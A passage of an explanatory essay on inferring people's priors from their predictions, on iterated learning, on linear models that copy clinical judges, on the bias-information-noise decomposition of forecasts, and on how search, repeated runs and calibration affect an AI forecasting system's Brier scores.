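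Differences in how doctors use terms are harder to deal with. Hasman reports that doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which changes the likelihoods and can make the program dangerous. If doctors at one hospital record "rebound tenderness" for mild discomfort and those at another only for severe pain, the term is different evidence at each hospital. More records from the first hospital would make its frequencies more precise but wouldn't make them right for the second. The hospitals had to train their doctors to use the terms in the same way before the program could work well, and the more records it uses from elsewhere, the more people have to share those definitions.

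## Recovering people's priors in the laboratory

The Leeds clinicians stated their probabilities outright. Psychologists have tried to infer people's priors indirectly, by asking for predictions and working backwards to the prior that would have produced those predictions. If this works, we could identify the prior a machine would get from people, separately from people's other limits.

### Predicting a film's takings

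Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from a single number. One question gave a film's box-office takings so far and asked for the final total. Others asked how long a man of a certain age would live, or how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. Each student saw only one of five starting values for each quantity, so the researchers could see how the group's predictions changed with that value.

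Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which most films take little and a few take enormous amounts. The prior probability of a total T is then proportional to T to the power of −γ, where a larger γ means fewer blockbusters. The researchers assumed that people are equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its takings, which makes the likelihood of the current figure t equal to 1/T for any total of at least t. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

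P(total is more than x, given takings of t so far) = (t/x)^γ.

A good guess is the median, the value that the total is equally likely to fall above or below. Setting the probability to one half gives a median of 2^(1/γ) times t. For real films the multiple is about 1.5, so the predicted total for a film that has taken $40 million is about $60 million.

We can also work backwards from a person's prediction to their prior. A multiple of 1.5 means that γ is about 1.7. A student who predicted $80 million would be using a multiple of 2, which means a γ of 1 and a world with more blockbusters than ours. But one prediction doesn't show what shape of distribution a student has in mind. A student who predicted $60 million could have added $20 million instead of multiplying by 1.5, and for some distributions adding a constant is the best rule. Asking about a film that has taken only $6 million would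 distinguish the two rules, because multiplying gives $9 million and adding gives $26 million.

The right prediction rule varies from one quantity to another. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that multiplying age by 1.5 would mean predicting that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve, so about 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51. The students' median predictions followed the appropriate rule for each quantity. For lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives, they were indistinguishable from the best predictions given the real distributions.

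The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. The best rule is to add a constant, which is about 6.5 years according to historical records. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh ruled, the median answer was 30 years, which implies adding about 12.4 years. Predictions based on that prior closely matched the first group's. The students had apparently reasoned well from a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs ruled, so a machine that copied their prior would make the same error until it was given some historical records.

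### Individuals or crowds

These results are medians over many students, each of whom made only one prediction about films. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei replied in 2008, in a paper also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, that the medians might be accurate even if individual students' predictions were not. In their model, a person remembers only a few examples and answers with the smallest one that is large enough to be possible. If none is large enough, she raises the number in the question by a fixed proportion.

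Someone who remembers relatives dying at 70 and 89 will predict that a man of 50 will live to 70. If the remembered deaths were at 14 and 36, neither helps, and the person will guess a little above 50. Neither person knows much about lifespans, but the median guess of many such people can be close to the best prediction. A model in which each person guesses this way from two remembered examples reproduced the students' medians more precisely than the Bayesian model did.

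If Mozer and his colleagues are right, one person's prior would be poor, and developers who want to collect a human prior would have to combine many people's.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) explain in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that it would be hard to settle the matter just by asking each person more questions, because nobody knows which examples a given person remembers. If the experimenters choose the remembered examples to fit the person's answers, the model becomes very flexible. If they assume the person remembers new ones each time, it is no longer a model of someone who knows only two examples. They instead used iterated learning, in which the answers from one round supply the evidence for the next.

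### How a chain reaches the prior

Iterated learning usually involves a chain of people. The first person learns from some data and answers questions, and her answers become the data for the second person, and so on. Under certain conditions the result is predictable, unlike in the children's game where a whispered message turns into nonsense.

We can use the bags of poker chips from the experiments on conservatism, one 70% blue and the other 70% red. This time every learner gives the mostly blue bag a prior of 80%. Each learner sees one chip, decides which bag it came from, and draws a chip from that bag to show the next learner. The learners decide by sampling from their posterior, which means they choose each bag with its posterior probability. A learner who sees a blue chip therefore chooses the mostly blue bag 90% of the time, and a learner who sees a red chip chooses it 63% of the time.

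If the first chip comes from the mostly red bag, the first learner has a 71% chance of choosing the mostly blue bag, the second a 79% chance and the third almost exactly 80%. If the first chip comes from the mostly blue bag, the chance is 82% for the first learner and 80% for every later one. The first chip soon stops affecting the choice, which then depends only on the prior.

To see why, imagine that one learner's choice already follows the prior. The chips she draws will then be blue and red exactly as often as the next learner expects before seeing one. The next learner's posteriors, averaged over those chips, must equal the prior, because

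Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h), where the sum runs over all possible data d.

So the next choice follows the prior too, as does every later choice in the chain. Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain converges to the prior from any starting point if it meets some simple conditions, such as being able to move eventually from any hypothesis to any other.

The result depends on sampling. A learner who always picks the more probable bag will pick the mostly blue one whatever she sees, because even after a red chip its probability is 63%. The chain will then show a 100% preference for that bag, although its prior is 80%. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that, for the same reason, a feature found in nearly every language may reflect only a weak preference in the people who learn them.

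### Straight lines from random dots

The same three researchers had tested the method with a group of people in 2007, on a problem where earlier experiments had suggested the prior. When people learn how one quantity depends on another, they tend to expect a straight line that slopes upwards.

The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a series of horizontal bars and learned how tall a vertical bar should be for each width. After 50 examples with feedback, the student predicted the heights for 50 widths without feedback, and these predictions became the next student's training examples. The first student's examples in each chain followed an upward line, a downward line or a U-shaped curve, or were paired at random.

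In 28 of the 32 chains, the students settled on an upward line, usually after only a few generations. Three chains ended with a downward line and one didn't settle. This fits a prior that strongly favours upward lines but gives some probability to downward ones. The researchers acknowledged that they would need far more data to measure that probability.

The students may also have ended with straight lines because lines are easy to remember. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* proposes that two processes could shape such chains: information that is easier to store survives more often, and people guess at what they have forgotten. The final straight line looks the same either way, but only the guessing clearly reflects a prior.

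Lewandowsky and colleagues then ran chains of predictions within individuals to test the two accounts of everyday predictions. Each person predicted a total, and the next question about that quantity gave her a starting value drawn at random between zero and her last answer. Someone who remembers only deaths at 70 and 89 will soon get a starting age below 70 and answer 70. Every later starting age will also be below 70, so she will keep answering 70. Someone who samples from a posterior based on the full distribution will keep giving varied answers, and over a long chain these will follow her prior.

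People's answers fitted the full distribution rather than the two fixed memories. This is good evidence that individuals know more than a couple of examples. They could still be answering from memory, because someone who remembers many examples and recalls a different few each time could also give varied answers.

### Chains of people who disagree

The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated learners with different priors. Each simulated learner heard ten sentences of an invented language, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten sentences for the next learner.

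Half of the learners weakly expected the rule to apply, as if they had already heard three sentences and two of them followed it. The other half strongly expected it not to, as if they had heard 11 sentences and only one followed it. Chains made up of only the first group settled at 67% of sentences following the rule, and chains of only the second group settled at 9%. A mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two.

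This happens because learners with weak priors adjust more readily to the data. If five of the ten sentences follow the rule, a learner with the weak prior will expect it in 54% of new sentences, 13 points below where she started. A learner with the strong prior will expect it in only 29%. In the mixed chain, the learners with weak priors ended up following the rule 36% of the time, far below the 67% they would have reached alone, while those with strong priors moved only from 9% to 17.5%.

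A small minority of learners with strong priors can have a large effect. When 95% of simulated learners had no preference and 5% were almost certain that the rule applied, the rule appeared in almost 80% of sentences. When the learners always chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one, nearly all of them eventually followed the rule. Navarro and colleagues also ran an experiment with people and concluded that large individual differences make the method unusable for measuring priors.

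Running each chain within one person avoids this problem, since her prior presumably stays much the same throughout. But these chains take more of her time, and she may remember her earlier answers. Amplification and other schemes in which people build on one another's judgements could have the same problem, with outcomes that reflect the most stubborn participants rather than the typical ones.

Errors in weighing evidence can distort a chain even when everyone has the same prior. In another of the simulations, jurors take a straw poll on a notepad, and each can read the previous juror's vote from the dents in the paper. All the jurors have seen the same trial and think there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff is right. But they treat the previous vote as independent evidence that is 90% reliable, even though it adds no new information. In the long run, 67% vote for the plaintiff. An experimenter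 who took this result as the jurors' prior would overestimate the prior by seven percentage points.

Some errors matter less. If the learners with the poker chips gave each chip half its proper logarithmic weight, their chain would settle at 80.8% instead of 80%. The method can therefore be fairly accurate for people whose only error is conservatism, at least in a case this simple.

### One set of predictions, several priors

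The calculation for films has a similar weakness. It assumes that a person gives the evidence its full weight and answers with the median. The three people in the table all predict 1.5 times the current takings for every film, although they have different priors and use the evidence differently.

| How she uses the evidence | γ in her prior | Of films that take $10 million, the share she expects to reach $100 million | Prediction from one figure of $40 million | Prediction from two figures, the larger being $40 million |
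|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, answers with the median | 1.7 | 20% | $60 million | $52 million |
| Half weight, answers with the median | 2.2 | 6% | $60 million | $55 million |
| Full weight, answers with the average | 3.0 | 1% | $60 million | $53 million |

No question of the original kind could distinguish these people. Someone who assumed full weight and a median answer would conclude that the half-weight person expects about three times as many blockbusters as she actually does, and a machine given this prior would start from beliefs she doesn't hold.

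The last column supposes that each person learns the film's takings at two random moments instead of one. Each person's prediction should then move closer to the larger figure, but at a different rate. In principle, then, experimenters can tell the people apart by changing the amount of evidence. The predictions differ by only $1–3 million, though, so the experimenters would need many answers from people who answered fairly consistently.

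Critics of Bayesian psychology have made this flexibility one of their main complaints. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that many Bayesian models had too little connection to how the mind works or to people's actual surroundings. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis added in 2012 that theorists could adjust the prior, the likelihood and the cost of errors after the fact to make a model fit almost any behaviour. A good fit would then be weak evidence that people had the prior it assumed.

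Defenders of the models replied that they use the models to generate hypotheses and rarely claim that people reason optimally. They agreed that such a claim needs strong constraints. By that standard, Griffiths and Tenenbaum have a good case on films, because they took the distribution from 5,302 real films and adjusted nothing to fit the students' answers. Their case on pharaohs' reigns is a little weaker, but they at least asked separate students how long a typical reign was.

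The researchers had no agreed distribution for time spent on hold on the telephone, so they looked for the prior that best fitted the students' answers. It was a power law with a γ of 2.43, which implies that a person who has waited three minutes expects to wait about four in total. That prior could be right, but the students' answers can't confirm it, because the researchers chose it to fit those answers.

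### Errors from too few samples

Instead of adjusting the prior, researchers can model the limits on people's thinking. Edward Vul and colleagues, including Griffiths and Tenenbaum, argued in 2014 that people may make decisions by drawing a few samples from the correct posterior. A person asked about the $40 million film would imagine one or a few possible totals and answer from those. People's predictions would vary widely even if they all had the same accurate prior. If each person answered from a single sample, about a quarter would predict more than $90 million, but the group's median would be $60 million.

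Taking few samples can be sensible. Consider someone who has to choose repeatedly between two options, where the probability that the first is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If she could work out each probability exactly, she would be right 75% of the time. If she draws a single sample and chooses the option it favours, she will be right 67% of the time, and with a majority of three samples she will be right 70% of the time. If drawing a sample and giving an answer each take a second, she will make about 20 correct choices a minute with one sample per decision and about ten with three.

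On this account, similar answers can come from a limit on knowledge or a limit on computation. In Mozer's model, someone who answers from two remembered deaths knows very little. But if she has a large store of memories and consults only two at a time, her prior is good and the limit is computational. A machine with the same prior could draw thousands of samples and do much better than she does. If the two deaths are all she knows, extra samples would just repeat them.

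In 2020, Falk Lieder and Griffiths turned the idea into a general method called resource-rational analysis. The researcher lists the mental procedures a person could use and finds the one with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for time and effort. If people's errors match that procedure's errors, the researcher can attribute them to limited computation rather than to a strange prior. For example, someone who estimates a quantity by adjusting a starting number may do best to stop early, which leaves her estimate too close to that number. Sampling models can also explain why an event may seem more probable when someone lists the ways it could happen.

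This partly answers Jones and Love, because the models now describe a mental process. But the penalty they place on thinking is one more quantity theorists can adjust. The account is most convincing when researchers change that penalty and leave everything else alone. If they pay people more for accuracy or give them longer to answer, errors from too few samples should shrink, while those from a wrong prior should remain.

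### Separating the prior from the processing

Different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss function can lead to indistinguishable behaviour. *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) proposes a way to test a set of models for this problem, which can help researchers design better experiments.

More recent work is less pessimistic. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* presents a mathematical argument that researchers can, under broad conditions, recover both a person's prior and the way her mind encodes evidence without knowing either in advance. In practice, to recover them reliably, researchers often need to test people at several levels of noise, for instance with both clear and blurred images. A person relies more on her prior when the image is blurred, so the change in her answers shows how strongly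 the prior influences her. The table of film predictions follows the same logic, with two figures in place of a clearer image. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* makes a closely related claim for cases where researchers already know which errors the person is trying to avoid. For the film predictions, they would need to know whether she answers with the median or the average.

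*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) applies this kind of model to probabilities. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. The paper attributes this to the brain encoding probabilities imprecisely, then making the best possible estimate from the imprecise signal. It shows mathematically that this pattern implies more precise encoding near 0% and 100% than in the middle. If this is right, a person who says a hypothesis has a 2% chance may be giving a distorted report of her own belief. Christiano's method would inherit such distortions if it relied on people stating probabilities directly. This is another reason to prefer Barnes's suggestion of asking which of two texts is more plausible.

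These methods still assume that people apply something like Bayes's rule. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, argue that researchers should test this separately from whether a Bayesian model fits people's answers. A person who ignores all but the most informative clue isn't using Bayes's rule, but her answers can match those of a Bayesian reasoner with an extreme prior. An experimenter could then recover a prior from her answers that she never held.

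Xue and Rahnev suggest simple tasks with many conditions, such as judging which way a faint striped pattern is tilted. Combining four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast would give 64 conditions, enough to distinguish models that make the same predictions in a few of them. Some experiments have compared models of how confident people are in what they see. In the models that did better, confidence depends on the strength of the evidence and isn't calculated with Bayes's rule. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary, and judging a faint pattern is very different from judging whether a scientific theory is plausible.

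If people judge theories in a similar way, a prior recovered from their answers would summarise how they behave with the amounts of evidence the experimenters tried. It would less reliably predict what they would conclude from a million times as much evidence, which is what a system like Christiano's needs to predict.

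## Bias, inconsistency and missing information in human forecasts

Researchers can measure how much inconsistency reduces a person's accuracy without first working out her prior. One way is to build a formula that copies her judgements and check whether it is more accurate than she is.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

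For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scale scores by a weight and adds the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using information about which ratings were right. He used the real diagnoses only afterwards, to score the psychologists and their formulas. The table gives the correlation between each set of ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

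| | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula copied from the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate copied formula | 0.43 |
| Best formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The formula beat the psychologist it copied in 25 of the 29 cases, and no psychologist beat their formula by more than about 0.01. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula still won 72% of the comparisons.

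### Why a copy can beat the original

Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they rate the same profile differently on different days. A formula keeps a psychologist's usual weights and drops this variation. But it also drops any real skill at spotting patterns that a weighted sum can't express. An equation from earlier research on judgement separates the two effects:

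accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

- G is the correlation between the predictions of the psychologist's formula and those of the best formula, so it measures how good her weights are.
- Re is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the diagnoses.
- Rs is the correlation between her formula's predictions and her actual ratings.
- C is the correlation between what her formula misses in her ratings and what the best formula misses in the diagnoses. It is positive if she notices useful patterns that neither formula captures.

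For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. A formula that applies her weights every time has an accuracy of G × Re, or 0.31. Its consistency adds 0.07 and leaving out her other insights subtracts 0.05, so the net gain is just under 0.03.

Rs is an imperfect measure of consistency, because the judgments of someone who applied a complicated rule perfectly would also differ from a weighted sum. This task should have favoured such people, since psychologists widely believed that the important differences between the two kinds of patient were in patterns across the scales.

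A psychologist's weights limit the accuracy of a formula that uses them, however consistently it applies them. Applying the weights consistently closed only about a sixth of the gap in accuracy between the typical psychologist and the best formula. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists improved accuracy more, probably because it also evened out differences in their weights. A formula that copied the average judgment was no more accurate than the average itself, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

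### The size of the gain, and how little the weights matter

Later studies found similar gains on other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of formulas copied from them averaged 0.64. The gain was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent or less experienced. The formula estimates may be slightly too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated them as G × Re and did not test each formula on new cases.

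Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy, because such feedback is rare in practice. The formulas did better in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with an uncertainty range that included zero for experts. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23, but only some of the studies had enough data for the correction.

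The formulas' accuracy may depend little on the judges' weights. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes presents evidence that formulas also beat clinical intuition when their weights are guessed or all equal. One reason is that useful clues are often correlated. Suppose two clues have a correlation of 0.5. A formula that weights them equally and one that gives the first clue three times the weight of the second will make predictions that have a correlation of 0.96.

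In a similar case from Goldberg's study, a formula that added three of the scale scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, higher than any psychologist or any formula modeled on a psychologist. Someone still has to choose the clues and know whether each one raises or lowers the forecast, and known diagnoses had probably helped with that choice in Goldberg's case. But when the clues overlap, a formula can beat a person without learning much from that person about how important each clue is.

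### Bias, information and noise

To copy a judge with a formula, researchers need to know which clues she used. They seldom know this about people who forecast world events, because those people can draw on anything they read. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes the BIN model, which needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. The paper introduces the model with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads.

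The table describes five forecasters over many rounds. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if both tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tosses | always 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
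| The result of the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
| The result of an unrelated toss, which she takes for the first | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 |
| The results of one real toss and one unrelated toss, which she takes for the two real ones | 0% or 100% | 25% | 0.250 |

Someone who knows the first toss has partial information, so her forecasts vary with the outcomes. Believing that the coin favours heads creates bias, because the average forecast is too high. Mistaking an unrelated toss for a real one creates noise, which is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. The forecaster in the last row has as much real information as the one in the second row, but her noise makes her less accurate than someone who knows nothing and always forecasts 25%.

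For real events, the model imagines adding up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that hasn't appeared yet. The event happens if the total, Z\*, is above zero. Across many events, Z\* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. A forecaster makes her own estimate of the total, Z, from whatever she has noticed. The three terms are then

- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*;
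- information = covariance of Z and Z\*, which measures how far they move together and runs from 0 for no knowledge to 1 for complete knowledge;
- noise = variance of Z − information.

The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster therefore gives the probability that would be correct if she had neither. That probability is Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x.

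### Estimating the three terms

If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, researchers can't tell from that forecast alone whether the cause was bias, noise, missing information or bad luck. But they can look for patterns in many people's forecasts of many events.

We convert each forecast to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose half of the events happen. A group's converted forecasts average 0.61 for events that happened and −0.11 for those that didn't, and their overall variance is 1.56.

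The gap of 0.72 measures how well the forecasts track the outcomes. Z\* averages about 0.8 for events that happen and −0.8 for those that don't, a gap of 1.6. Dividing 0.72 by 1.6 gives a covariance of 0.45 between the converted forecasts and Z\*. Each converted forecast is Z divided by √(1 − information), so this covariance equals information / √(1 − information). Solving for information gives 0.36.

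The square root is then 0.8, which we can use to recover Z. The converted forecasts average 0.25 overall, so Z averages 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. An unbiased group would average zero, so the bias is 0.2. The variance of Z is 1.56 × 0.64, or 1.0, and subtracting the information leaves noise of 0.64.

Satopää and colleagues use a fuller Bayesian version of this calculation, which compares two groups on the same questions and allows for similar errors within a group. This version estimates one value of each term per group, so it describes the average member of each group, not individuals.

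### What improved forecasts in the tournaments

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability and some to teams. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

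The BIN analysis covers the forecasts people held on yes-or-no questions 30 days before each answer was known. The table shows how much each change reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score under the model.

| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
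| Training for teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork without training | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork with training | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters compared with untrained individuals | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Less noise accounts for over 80% of the gain from training and about half of each of the gains from teamwork and from selecting superforecasters. The researchers did not expect the result for training, because they had designed it to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. They suggest that training helped people turn vague feelings such as "very likely" into numbers more consistently. The superforecasters' low noise is less surprising, because very noisy forecasters would rarely have been accurate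 enough to qualify.

Superforecasters also had far more information than untrained individuals (0.60 compared with 0.32) and less noise (0.28 compared with 1.02). Yet in the table, the gain in information accounts for only about a third as much of the improvement as the reduction in noise. This is partly because of how the method divides the improvement between two changes that depend on each other.

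Suppose one group of forecasters knows nothing and is so noisy that it says 0% or 100% at random, while another knows everything and has no noise. If half of all events happen, their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0. Removing the first group's noise lowers its score to 0.25, and then adding information lowers it to 0. If we add the information first, the score stays at 0.5 until we remove the noise, so removing the noise accounts for the full 0.5. The method averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders, a measure from game theory called the "Shapley value". Here removing noise accounts for 0.375 of the improvement and adding information for 0.125, although a perfect score requires both changes.

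By the same accounting, noise caused about half of the comparison groups' total error, and bias and missing information caused the rest. Removing noise alone would not necessarily halve the error.

### Bias is not the prior

The coin-tosser's bias came from a false belief about the coin. But the model's bias term measures only whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, so it can miss a bad prior that makes some forecasts too high and others too low.

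For example, suppose half the questions are about elections, where 30% end in a change, and half are about treaties, where 10% do. Someone who mixes up these rates and knows nothing else will forecast 10% for every election and 30% for every treaty. Her average forecast is 20%, which is correct, so the model will estimate almost no bias. It will classify most of her error as noise, because her forecasts vary in a way that doesn't help predict the outcomes. She would make the same mistakes if asked again, but a record of past elections and treaties would correct them.

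Forecasts can also be biased even when the forecaster's beliefs are not. In the last ten days before an answer was known, the superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary trained teams, because they gave too little probability to late changes. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win the tournament. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will improve her score slightly each time it doesn't happen, and may come first if she is lucky. If they are right, a system that treated these forecasts as beliefs would copy a tournament strategy.

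### Information mixes evidence and reasoning

The model's information term reflects the evidence that forecasters use, which may be less than they have seen. A person who never read an important report can have the same value as one who read it but did not understand what it implied. The term therefore depends on both what evidence forecasters have access to and, in part, how well they can process it.

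Conservatism causes a similar problem. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster has an information value of 0.20 and no bias or noise. She then becomes too cautious and halves each forecast's distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations on a bell curve, so a forecast of 69% becomes 60%. Her evidence hasn't changed, but because noise can't be negative, the model can account for her caution only through a lower information value, of about 0.1 or less. Giving her more to read would not correct her excessive caution.

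If she exaggerates instead and doubles the distance, 69% becomes 84%. The model's estimates are then 0.36 for information and 0.28 for noise, although she has learned nothing and would give the same answer every time. Satopää and colleagues deliberately count overconfidence as noise. Some of the gain from training may therefore have come from teaching people to avoid extreme forecasts, which was one of its aims, rather than from making them more consistent.

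Noise can also come from a stable habit. A forecaster might always raise her estimate of the chance of war when a particular columnist sounds gloomy, even if his gloom doesn't help predict war. A formula that copied her judgments would keep this habit, but averaging her forecasts with those of people who read other columnists would dilute it.

This may help explain why noise looks so much more important in the tournaments than in Goldberg's study. By the BIN estimates, the correlation between an untrained individual's Z and the true total was about 0.28, and removing all noise would raise it to 0.57. Goldberg's formulas raised the typical psychologist's accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.31. The tasks and measures differed, and his formulas also removed a narrower kind of error.

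The estimates depend on the assumption that forecasters don't correct for their own noise. A forecaster with information of 0.36 and noise of 0.64 could discount her impressions properly if she knew how unreliable they were. Her forecasts would then look exactly like those of someone with information of 0.13 and no noise. As with people's priors, we can't always tell from forecasts alone which explanation is right.

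### How well the model holds up

Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might absorb errors in the model. They tested the method on simulated forecasts that broke some of its assumptions, and it still recovered the true values fairly well. On the tournament data, removing bias or noise from the model made it worse at predicting new results, but requiring both groups to have the same information made little difference.

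The published estimates imply Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, compared with actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The difference between the groups is about right, but the model exaggerates both groups' errors. One possible cause is the treatment of extreme forecasts. A forecast of 0% has no finite position on the bell curve, so the researchers changed such forecasts to 0.01%. If the event doesn't happen, a 0.01% forecast adds almost nothing to the Brier score, but it lies far out on the bell curve and may increase the estimate of noise.

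In a small experiment, people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate with or betray the other. One group saw about twice as many rounds as the others. The researchers changed a few moves at random in the record they showed a second group, and in a third group's record they changed some cooperative moves to betrayals but never the reverse. The model correctly identified these changes as information, noise and bias, respectively, which is good evidence that it can detect differences in what people see. To test whether it can separate evidence from reasoning, researchers would also have to show people the same rounds but give them different amounts of time to think.

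Satopää, Salikhov and their two colleagues later used the model to study ways of combining forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They report that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, and Bayesian methods also reduce bias and draw more information from the group. A machine that only averages people's forecasts would therefore miss some of what the group knows. Others have since applied the BIN model to AI forecasters, including in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026).

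## What search, repeated sampling and calibration add to AI forecasters

Researchers who study human forecasters have to infer noise and missing information from patterns in the forecasts. Developers of AI forecasters can test these sources of error more directly. They can remove the search tool, run the system again with no memory of its first answer, or change how it combines its results, and see how its accuracy changes.

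### How an AI forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It uses a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, most of it written by people. The model, OpenAI's o3, runs ten times on each question. In each run it searches for news, uses the results to choose further searches, and then gives a probability. A second language model, the supervisor, reads the reasoning from all ten runs and searches again to settle disagreements. If the supervisor reports high confidence in a new forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Finally, a formula moves the result further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

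Alur and colleagues measure accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The table shows results for 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data such as share prices.

| Version | Brier score |
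|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, with all queries written at the start | 0.1174 |
| Search, with each query free to depend on earlier results | 0.1140 |
| One run, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs, with search | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor, before the final correction | 0.1125 |
| Complete system | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

Even without search, the model did far better than someone who always says 50%, so most of its accuracy on these questions came from what it had learned in training and from its reasoning. Search, repeated sampling and calibration each added a little more.

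### Search and access to evidence

Search made much more difference on newer questions. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on prediction markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within about a week, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without search, the model would have done better by always answering 50%, so it must often have been confidently wrong. The ForecastBench questions dated from July 2024, less than two months after OpenAI's stated knowledge cutoff for o3. By August 2025, the cutoff was more than a year in the past, which probably explains much of why search helped more, although 64 questions is a small sample.

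Earlier studies found that search did not help, which Alur and colleagues attribute partly to poor searching. For example, Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system used a fixed search procedure and could not follow up on what it found. With the weaker of two search providers, a procedure of this kind scored 0.1217, barely better than no search.

More searching doesn't always improve forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 to forecast 37 events. In one, the model worked out which quantities it needed to know and then looked them up. In the other, it searched freely and then built its analysis. The first method used about 12 searches per question instead of 24 and scored slightly better (0.080 compared with 0.088, where lower is better).

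A human forecaster could in principle read most of the pages an AI forecaster reads, but wouldn't have time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long.

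### Repeated runs

Runs of the same model differ because chance affects the words it produces, including its search queries. Averaging ten runs evens out this variation and combines evidence from different searches. This improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In a larger test, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

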